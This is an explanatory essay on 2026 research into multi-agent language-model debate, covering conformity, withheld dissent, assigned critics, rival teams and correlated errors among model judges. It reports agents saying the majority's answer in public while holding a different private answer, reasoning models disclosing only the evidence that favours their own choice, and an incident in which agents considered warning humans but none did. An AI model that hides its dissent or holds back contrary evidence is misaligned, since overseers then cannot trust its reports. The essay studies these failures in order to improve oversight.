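An agent that switches to a peer's answer may have followed the crowd, noticed its own mistake, or been about to change its answer anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (June 2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues separated these possibilities using five copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The agents first answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions alone, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. The experimenters then had each agent reconsider three times, each time starting from its first answer: once on its own, once after seeing the others' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

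| Condition | Agents that changed their answer (disputed questions) | Agents that were right (disputed questions) | Majority right (all questions) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

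More than a third of the agents changed their answer on disputed questions without hearing from anyone. A study that attributed every change during a debate to peer influence would therefore greatly exaggerate it.

The majority answer was right 77.35% of the time both after full debate and after each agent reconsidered alone. On 107 questions, the team was right after debate but wrong after reconsidering alone, and on another 107 the reverse was true. Individual agents became more accurate in the debate, but an agent that joins an already correct majority doesn't change the team's answer.

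To study persuasion itself, Hao and colleagues excluded every agent that had changed its answer when alone. In 960 of the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. They call this "strict conformity", but the switch corrected a wrong answer in 349 cases, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316.

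These totals make the agents look less discerning than they were. Any peer who disagrees can mislead an agent that starts out right, but an agent that starts out wrong can be corrected only if some peer is right, and about half the wrong agents had no such peer. Of those that did, 33% switched to the right answer, after an adjustment for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, compared with 24% of initially right agents that switched to a wrong one. So GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to adopt a peer's right answer than a wrong one, unlike the agents in Choi's model.

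Another 487 agents kept their answers when they saw only their peers' answers but switched after reading the peers' arguments. Of these, 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right, so the arguments did not make this group more accurate overall. These agents had already resisted once, so they are not a representative sample of how GPT-4o responds to arguments.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to decide what four peers would say. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of the four gave the right answer, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. A team with a shared blind spot stays near the 5.6% figure because nobody in the discussion offers the right answer. Even when a lone dissenter does offer it, GPT-4o usually still answers wrongly.

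Telling agents to resist their peers is not enough by itself. Hao and colleagues tried discouraging agents from adopting their peers' answers, whether or not those answers were right. This prevented good changes as well as bad ones, and they detected no gain in accuracy.

### A threshold for withheld dissent

None of this explains why some researchers find that discussion corrects a wrong majority while others find that it doesn't. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (September 2026) that the outcome depends on how often agents withhold dissent by stating the majority's answer in public while giving a different one in private.

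They derive a threshold by imagining a team in which almost every agent has the wrong answer and a small fraction has the right one. Each agent can see at least three others, so an agent with the right answer always faces a wrong majority. Two things can then happen:

- With probability c, the agent withholds its answer and repeats the majority's. It then adopts the majority's answer privately as well, with probability a. The right side loses a share ca of its members this way.
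- With probability 1 − c, the agent states the right answer. Its dissent makes some wrong agents reconsider, but the agent also reconsiders because everyone contradicts it.

Let ρ be the probability that an agent reconsiders when everyone it sees disagrees, and r the probability that reconsidering leads to the right answer. An agent that speaks up wins over ρr others on average, and has a probability ρ(1 − r) of being talked out of its own answer. The difference is the net correction rate:

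γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

In each round, the fraction with the right answer is therefore multiplied by about

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

It grows when (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, in other words when spoken dissent wins more agents than silent conformity loses. Solving for c gives the highest withholding rate from which a team can recover:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 40% of the time, the correct minority grows by about 16% a round. If they withhold 70% of the time, it shrinks by about 17% a round and eventually disappears.

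The formula suggests two remedies. Agents can speak up more often, which lowers c, or they can keep their private answer when they don't speak up, which lowers a. Halving a to 0.25 would raise c* to about 0.71. If agents never adopted answers they had given without believing them, c* would be 1, and the team could recover at any withholding rate short of total silence. But if reconsidering is no better than chance (r = 0.5), γ is zero and candour can't help. It also can't help if no agent starts with the right answer, because zero correct agents multiplied by any factor is still zero.

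### What instructions and reasoning changed

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models, using hidden profiles like those given to the students. In one task, five agents on a hiring panel had to choose between two candidates by counting the favourable findings about each. A shared briefing gave three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary agent also had one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it counted four to three in favour of the weaker candidate and chose wrongly. If five such agents pooled all their findings, they would count eleven for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker.

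Some teams also included agents with enough private findings to choose correctly by themselves. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation and could disclose one finding. Each agent was also asked for its recommendation again in a separate query and told that nobody on the panel would see the reply.

Some teams were told to answer honestly, because "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Others were told that the team valued agreement and that contradicting it in public would have bad consequences. A third set received neither instruction. Agents withheld least when told to answer honestly and most when told that the team valued agreement. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less the team gained from discussion.

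The same pattern appeared on another hidden-profile test and on a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on questions that required several documents. The kind of evidence mattered about as much as the instruction. Agents were most willing to dissent when a private clue ruled out one of the options, and least willing when it only slightly weakened the case for the majority's answer.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied how agreeable the debaters were, using eight instructions that ranged from thinking independently to preserving harmony at almost any cost. Teams did worst when every debater was very agreeable and best when they combined agreeable and contrary members.

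Yao and colleagues also looked at debates in which the agents disagreed and at least one had the right answer, and counted how often these failed to end with every agent right. With no special instructions, two copies of Llama-3.3-70B failed in 86% of such debates on common-sense questions, while three copies failed in 49%. These figures include debates that ended still in disagreement, so they don't measure only how often agents gave up a right answer.

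Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which usually helps them when they work alone. Surprisingly, discussion helped six such models more after Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off in five of them and down to its lowest setting in the sixth. In the hiring task, models that reasoned this way withheld less than older ones, but they stayed above their thresholds even when told to be honest. When they sided with the majority in public, they usually did so in private too, which made a high and c* low.

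The reasoning models also tended to disclose findings that supported their own choice and withhold findings that contradicted it. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it made poorer use of what it heard. These results are a reason to reward agents for disclosing evidence against their own answers, but they don't justify switching off reasoning in general, because the task needed little more than counting and each agent's main difficulty was missing information.

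The threshold is less well established than its neat formula makes it seem, because the researchers counted an agent as withholding whenever it stated the majority's answer after giving a different private answer in the previous round. That count includes agents that had just read new evidence and changed their minds for good reason.

The paper also reports a more direct test that controlled the public statements of four models. When agents had to state the majority's answer, discussion brought almost no gain. When each agent's private answer was published instead, only GPT-4o-mini did better. The other three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling-3.0-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not improve because their public answers already matched their private ones.

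GPT-4o-mini was complying, in the terms used for Asch's students, while the newer models had accepted the majority's answer. Asking the newer models to be candid would therefore change little.

Two other findings count against the details of the mathematical model. Its derivation assumes that agents reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they see, but when the researchers reshuffled the recorded dissent, agents did so in only a minority of cases. Teams that started with a wrong majority also recovered more often than the model predicted. They recovered when decisive clues came out, which the model omits because its agents exchange only answers.

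### What an agent still represents after it yields

An agent's private answer is still a written response to a prompt. In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou looked inside the model instead. They asked questions whose answers depend on an unstated premise, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which appears nowhere in the conversation. The agent first answered alone, and then three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome".

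The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens to translate the agent's internal activity, at the moment it began its second answer, into a ranking of tokens. Their score was how often the original premise appeared among the top 100 tokens, minus how often an unrelated name did. A score of 0 means that the two appeared equally often.

| Model | Gave in, own first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score after giving in, answer visible | Premise score after giving in, answer hidden |
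|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had just stated the majority's answer still clearly represented the premise behind their own answer. In Llama, this representation was negligible until the researchers hid the agent's first answer. Hiding that answer also changed how easily agents gave in to the majority, most of all in the smallest Qwen model. Whether agents can see their own earlier answers may therefore matter as much as what their peers say.

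The researchers then strengthened the internal signal for the premise to see whether the original answer would return. At the best setting, the answer returned in 41% of trials with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated signal. Strengthening the premise signal had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

The question itself mentions the Sagrada Familia, so a model may compute "Spain" just by reading it, whatever it then writes. Ni and Zou therefore do not claim that the agents secretly believed their first answer. A low score is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer regardless of their own, the premise almost disappeared in three of the models, even though the order gave the agents no reason to change their minds.

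The experiment covered only facts that a model knew fully, which made up between 3% and 9% of the collection. The peers repeated one sentence without arguing. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital city, so the results come from other kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces.

Reading the agents' internal states did not produce a better way to vote. The researchers let three copies debate freely and compared the agents' stated answers with the candidate answers ranked highest inside the model. After one round of debate, the stated answers were at least as accurate in all four models. An operator might still use internal readings to detect disagreement behind a unanimous answer.

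### Small models, old models and newer ones

Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than the best now available, because they are either small enough for a university to run or a few years old.

| Study | Models | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (7B and 32B), Llama-3.1-8B | 5 copies |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B | 10 copies |
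| Hao and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o | 5 copies |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B | 2 or 3 agents |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Nine, mostly light or older | 4 or 5 copies |
| Ni and Zou | Four, with 4 to 27 billion parameters | 1 agent and scripted peers |

The proof that expected belief stays constant applies to models of any size, but it assumes that agents only count answers, which may become less accurate as models get better at judging arguments. How often models change their answers varies widely, even among models of similar date. When Hao and colleagues repeated their solitary condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 74%, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. The rate also varies with the wording of the prompt. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

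*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026) tested models closer to the frontier, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Some teams consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others mixed it with different models. The teams debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys, under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

Two copies of Terra reported strong agreement with each other in 92% of replies under the friendly instruction and 17% under the hostile one. Yet across all the teams, between 92.2% and 96.6% of members ended with their initial choice.

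This might mean that newer models are harder to sway than GPT-4o, but the two studies aren't comparable. Hao and colleagues measured changes only on questions that had divided the team. The copies of Terra reported strong agreement in 87% of replies even without instructions about tone, so they may have had little to argue about. Opinion questions also have no right answer, so nobody can say whether an agent that kept its position should have changed it.

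In Qian's results, the hostile instruction produced far more recorded objections, but few members changed their position. Counting objections would therefore be a poor way for anyone monitoring such a team to judge whether it had really tested its answer.

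## Devil's advocates inside an AI collective

Anyone who runs a team of AI agents can choose what each agent reads, ask for its opinion before it hears anyone else's, and erase its memory of the last meeting. No intelligence director had such control over analysts. These powers make it easy to give the team the remedies that governments tried on people: an assigned critic, rival teams, a red team with its own rules, and a protected channel for dissent. Getting a critic that knows something the others don't is harder, because in a homogeneous team all the agents, including the critic, have the same weights, the numbers set in training that hold everything the model has learned.

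### What copies make easier

In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers without seeing the others' answers, so the operator has a record of its initial answer from before it could defer to the others. Kennedy's advisers left no such record before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and historians still argue about which of them privately agreed with the plan.

The operator can also deliberately split the evidence among agents. Secrecy rules did this by accident for Mann and Luntz, the Israeli officers who saw the 1973 war coming. For example, the operator can give one agent only the military movements and another only the reports about the enemy's intentions.

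Restarting an agent removes its memory of the consensus. A fresh copy that reads the raw reports and none of the earlier papers can't inherit other analysts' tentative judgments the way the drafters of the 2002 estimate on Iraq did.

AI agents have no careers to damage by raising a foolish objection, and a program can deliver their objections to the person deciding. Unlike with Israel's devil's advocate department, the operator can also run the same discussion a hundred times with the critic and a hundred times without, and count how often the conclusion changes.

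AI agents have no jobs to lose, but Mansuri and colleagues found that their agents still withheld dissent more often when warned about bad consequences. Erasing an agent's memory can also weaken dissent. In three of the four models that Ni and Zou tested, agents gave in to a wrong majority more often when they couldn't see their own earlier answer. A restarted agent should therefore finish its own assessment before seeing the team's.

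A bigger obstacle is that copies share what they learned in training. Suppose half the variance of each agent's error comes from training and half from the evidence it read. If ten copies read the same evidence, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 1 and they are worth one independent judge. If each reads different evidence, ρ falls to 0.5 and they are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges.

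Dividing the evidence also leaves each agent knowing less, which recreates the hidden profile. A program that collects every agent's findings and gives them all to a fresh copy might pool them more reliably than a discussion, because the reasoning models in Mansuri's hiring task tended to disclose findings that supported their own choice.

Still, copies of the same model don't always give the same answer. A model may have access to a fact but leave it out until it is prompted for reasons against the conclusion, and an assigned critic can bring out such facts. The critic can't supply a fact that was missing from both the training data and the evidence, and it may well fail to challenge a falsehood that every copy learned in training.

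### Critics that change sides

An assigned critic has to keep criticising, and in *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether language models do so in a system that rates political statements. Three agents, each a different model, assessed every statement, and each had a fact-check to read. One agent was critical, one was balanced, and one was charitable, looking for whatever was sound. Another model then classified the assessments to see whether the agents had kept to their roles.

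In separate tests of two of the roles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the critic and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the charitable advocate. Each model assessed 30 statements five times and also rated how well the facts supported them, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Agent's own rating of the facts | Critic kept its role | Charitable advocate kept its role |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% of 22 | – |
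| −1 | 78% of 72 | 0% of 75 |
| 0 | 0% of 2 | 51% of 35 |
| 1 | 0% of 32 | 100% of 40 |
| 2 | 0% of 22 | – |

The critic never kept its role when it rated the facts as favourable to a statement. One statement was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view with support in mainstream economics. The critic ended up defending it in two of five attempts.

Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts overrides its role, and does so more completely for the charitable advocate than for the critic, because the critic still kept its role 78% of the time at a rating of −1. But at −1 the facts are against the statement, so it is easy to criticise. The fair comparison is between the charitable advocate at −1 and the critic at 1, where the facts go against each role, and neither ever kept its role in those cases.

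The table probably overstates how decisive the facts were. Each agent supplied its own rating, so a critic that had softened for any other reason might also have rated the facts more favourably. The charitable advocate's instructions said that the fact-check took priority over its role, so it was partly following instructions when it changed sides. The rates also varied with the set-up, as the critic kept its role in 80% of assessments in the full three-agent system and about 52% in the separate test.

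The models also differed in how often they kept to their assigned role. Mistral Large stayed charitable in 67% of its assessments of English statements, compared with 39% for Claude. When Mistral dropped the role, it usually became neutral, while Claude more often attacked the statement it was supposed to defend.

A critic that sometimes gives up has one advantage over a critic that always objects. If it objects only when the facts look bad to it, a reader can learn from the objection how the model judges the facts. But if the copies share a blind spot, the facts look good to all of them. An agent given the American analysts' files of September 2002 and told to argue that Iraq had disarmed would be in the position of Dietrich's charitable advocate at −1, and would probably change sides when the team most needed its objections.

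An operator could have a program reject any paper that argues the wrong side and request another, though the replacement might be weak. It might work better to have an agent explain what would have to be true for an unlikely disaster to happen, as Israel's department does. The agent can do that without claiming that any of it is true, so its role doesn't require it to contradict the known facts.

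### Rival teams that drift together

Competitive analysis needs teams that start from different positions, and copies of one model often don't. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that five copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave only 1.45 different answers per question on average. They then drew ten answers and started the debate with the five that varied most. This raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was right from 79% to 91%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 74% to 90%.

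Some of that increase is lucky guessing, since ten attempts give more chances than five. But the model could often produce the right answer even when its first five attempts had missed it.

The teams didn't always choose the right answer when they had it. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, teams with a varied start scored 74.3% with Qwen and 68.7% with Llama, while a plain majority vote scored 76.4% and 71.1%. The selection method may explain the lower scores. Suppose seven of ten draws give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. The five most varied draws then include the right answer only twice, so it no longer has a majority. On most of the other question sets, the varied start beat the vote, by up to 4.5 percentage points. Promoting unusual answers helps when the usual one is wrong, but an operator seldom knows in advance when that is.

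Rival teams also have to keep their views distinct after reading each other's work. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) placed agents with different specialities, such as the wider economy or price patterns, in a simulated stock market built from real prices. Each agent proposed a portfolio, criticised the others' proposals and revised its own.

In one debate, four agents first proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. By the fifth round, all four proposed between 55% and 61%. Every final figure was higher than the highest initial proposal, so the agents had not compromised. Most of the convergence came at the first revision. Even when given strongly worded instructions not to converge, the agents ended up with similar, cash-heavy portfolios.

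A hard limit worked better than instructions in debates between two agents. When the agents' portfolios became too alike, the researchers made them revise again with no change larger than 10%. Over 35 market scenarios, this raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, by 0.14, while milder requests had no measurable effect. With a third agent, the gain shrank to 0.04, which could easily have been chance.

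The 0.14 could also have been chance, because the researchers tried several interventions and measured several outcomes for each. But it fits Choi and colleagues' finding that small models do better by voting than by debating. An agent that can change only a tenth of its portfolio has more or less voted before the discussion starts. Human teams could do the equivalent by sealing both written estimates before they exchange drafts, and giving the decision-maker the sealed versions whatever the teams later agree on.

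### A channel for doubt

Aman allows its analysts to write "different opinion" memoranda, but they seldom do. An agent's instructions can likewise tell it where to send doubts outside its team, but that helps only if it sends them. The explainer *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that in a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents, at least twenty asked themselves whether to take part and three considered warning humans. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found no evidence that any agent tried to do so. An operator shouldn't wait for agents to come forward, but can regularly ask each one in private whether it objects to anything, much as Mansuri and colleagues asked for private recommendations.

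How agents respond to an objection depends partly on what the operator has told them about one another. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to the instructions of three-agent teams and left the debate procedure unchanged. Depending on the version, the lines described how favourably the agents regarded one another, how far they trusted one another's statements, or how they responded to one another's proposals.

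On questions with right answers, teams with wholly positive relations usually scored lower than teams whose instructions didn't mention relations. In some versions, the positive teams agreed more often but were right less often when they did. Agreement was least reliable when the instructions made agents receptive to one another's proposals. Even a statement that relations were neutral changed the results. Shen and colleagues therefore advise leaving relations out of the instructions when accuracy matters, unless a test on the task supports including them. They also note that ordinary job titles imply relations, so calling one agent a manager and another a reviewer may have similar effects.

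An agent may also have a doubt too small to count as dissent. Zhu and colleagues had agents attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer, so that the others could give more weight to the surer ones. In Choi's mathematical model, where every answer counts equally, an agent with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one still has a belief of 0.6 after reading three right answers and two wrong ones. Confidence scores can change the agent's belief:

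- If the right answers come with a confidence of 8 and the wrong ones with 6, it adds 0.8 for each right answer and 0.6 for each wrong one. Its weights become 5.4 and 3.2, and its belief rises to 0.63.
- If the wrong answers come with the higher confidence, its weights become 4.8 and 3.6, and its belief falls to 0.57.

The method needs confidence to go with accuracy, but language models often give wrong answers with high confidence. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models with rewards for correct answers and realistic confidence. On MMLU, the trained teams scored 76.9% with Qwen and 72.0% with Llama, at most one percentage point above a vote among models without this training. On a harder set of science questions that the training did not cover, Llama gained 6.2 points. Most of that gain may have come from the extra training rather than the confidence scores, because a version trained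 without the confidence reward did almost as well when both versions began with varied answers.

Training on questions with known answers can correct overconfidence on similar questions. But like the analysts who believed in the Conception, every copy could be confidently wrong about something nobody has tested, and such training is much less likely to reveal that.

### The red team's umpire

In Millennium Challenge, the command whose ideas Van Riper was attacking also judged the results. An operator can give a red team of agents its own tools and information and let it attack in ways the planners didn't expect, but the operator also has to provide an umpire. If the red team is attacking software, a program can test whether the attack works. But a program can't check an assessment of what a foreign leader intends, so the operator may well ask another model to decide, perhaps another copy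 of the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models are biased judges. They had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key, and compared the marks with how similar each judge was to the model it judged.

A measure of similarity between models has to account for their accuracy, because accurate models often agree just by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91% instead, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model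 gives to each option.

Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

A model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it believes that answer. It will also reject right answers to questions it would have got wrong, so it underrates models that are more accurate than it is, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. A red team that has discovered the collective's blind spot faces the same problem if the umpire is another copy of the same model, because the red team is right about something the umpire gets wrong.

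The operator could tell the umpire to judge the quality of the reasoning rather than the conclusion, but the trading experiment suggests this might not help. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the agents' arguments for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal claims. More structured instructions raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84, but across 210 runs the correlation between the grades and the portfolios' returns was only 0.03. The stock market is an especially hard test, since prices already reflect most public information, and the models may have remembered some of the historical prices. Still, people can also argue well and forecast badly, as Team B did over the Backfire bomber.

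### Whether a different model helps

The obvious way to get a more independent critic is to use another company's model. To measure how much independence this adds, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

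Random choice is too low a baseline for how often models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 60% of mistakes fall on one wrong option and 20% on each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions and would appear among people too.

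Pairs of accurate models agreed on their mistakes more than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. Both results suggest that a collective of the best models would have less variety than one of mediocre models. But part of the trend may arise only because the few questions that strong models still miss are the most misleading ones, or ones with a wrong answer key.

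Using models from different companies made surprisingly little difference. In the first collection, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. In the second, the gap was about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added another 8.

The models' errors had even more in common in forecasting, which is closer to intelligence work than exam questions are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, and the models saw only each question and its background. All three tended to overestimate how likely the events were.

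| Pair of models | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.77 |

With a ρ of 0.77, the three models have an effective number of 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro puts it at about 1.3, but that is the formula's limit as the number of models grows.

The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, so that kind of leakage doesn't explain the result.

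A more serious problem is that forecasters can have correlated errors without making any mistake. If two people correctly put the chance of an event at 70%, both will be 30 points too low when it happens and 70 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors match perfectly because they had the same luck. The figure of 0.77 mixes shared luck of this kind with shared ignorance. There was certainly some ignorance, because the site's human forecasters had about half the average squared error of the best model. (They could also follow the news.)

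These models are old. Their successors are more accurate, and many can search the web, which might make their errors more similar or less similar. The task also matters. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues studied had an average ρ of only 0.21, which is much lower than 0.77 but still far from independent.

High correlation also does less damage to a critic than to an average. Averaging works only when errors cancel, but a critic is useful whenever it disagrees with a team that is wrong. Suppose another company's model is also wrong on half the questions that the team gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim's first collection. The model would then repeat the team's error on 30% of those questions and disagree on the other 70%. A copy that repeated the error 90% of the time would disagree on only 10%. Somebody would still have to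 find out who is right, and the critic would also raise false alarms.

Some of that disagreement can disappear once the models start talking, as it did in the mixed team that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, so it's safer to record the outside model's objection before it joins the discussion. Huang and colleagues tried different combinations of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their trading system, and in one falling market every combination produced the same portfolio. The portfolio split the money equally among the stocks, an obvious choice for anyone who is unsure, so this single case is weak evidence that the models reason similarly.

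Models from different companies probably make similar errors partly because they learned from much the same human writing. Spiro compared the subjects on which the models were overconfident with those on which human forecasters had been overconfident before ChatGPT appeared. The correlation was 0.87, but with only five subjects it could be a coincidence. If it is real, people who check an AI collective's work may share some of its blind spots.

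For many intelligence questions, new evidence may help more than a different model. If analysts had used AI models in 2002, a second company's model reading the same summaries of Curveball's reports would probably have rated them credible too. A copy of the first model might have done better if it had also read about the doubts of the one American who had met him.
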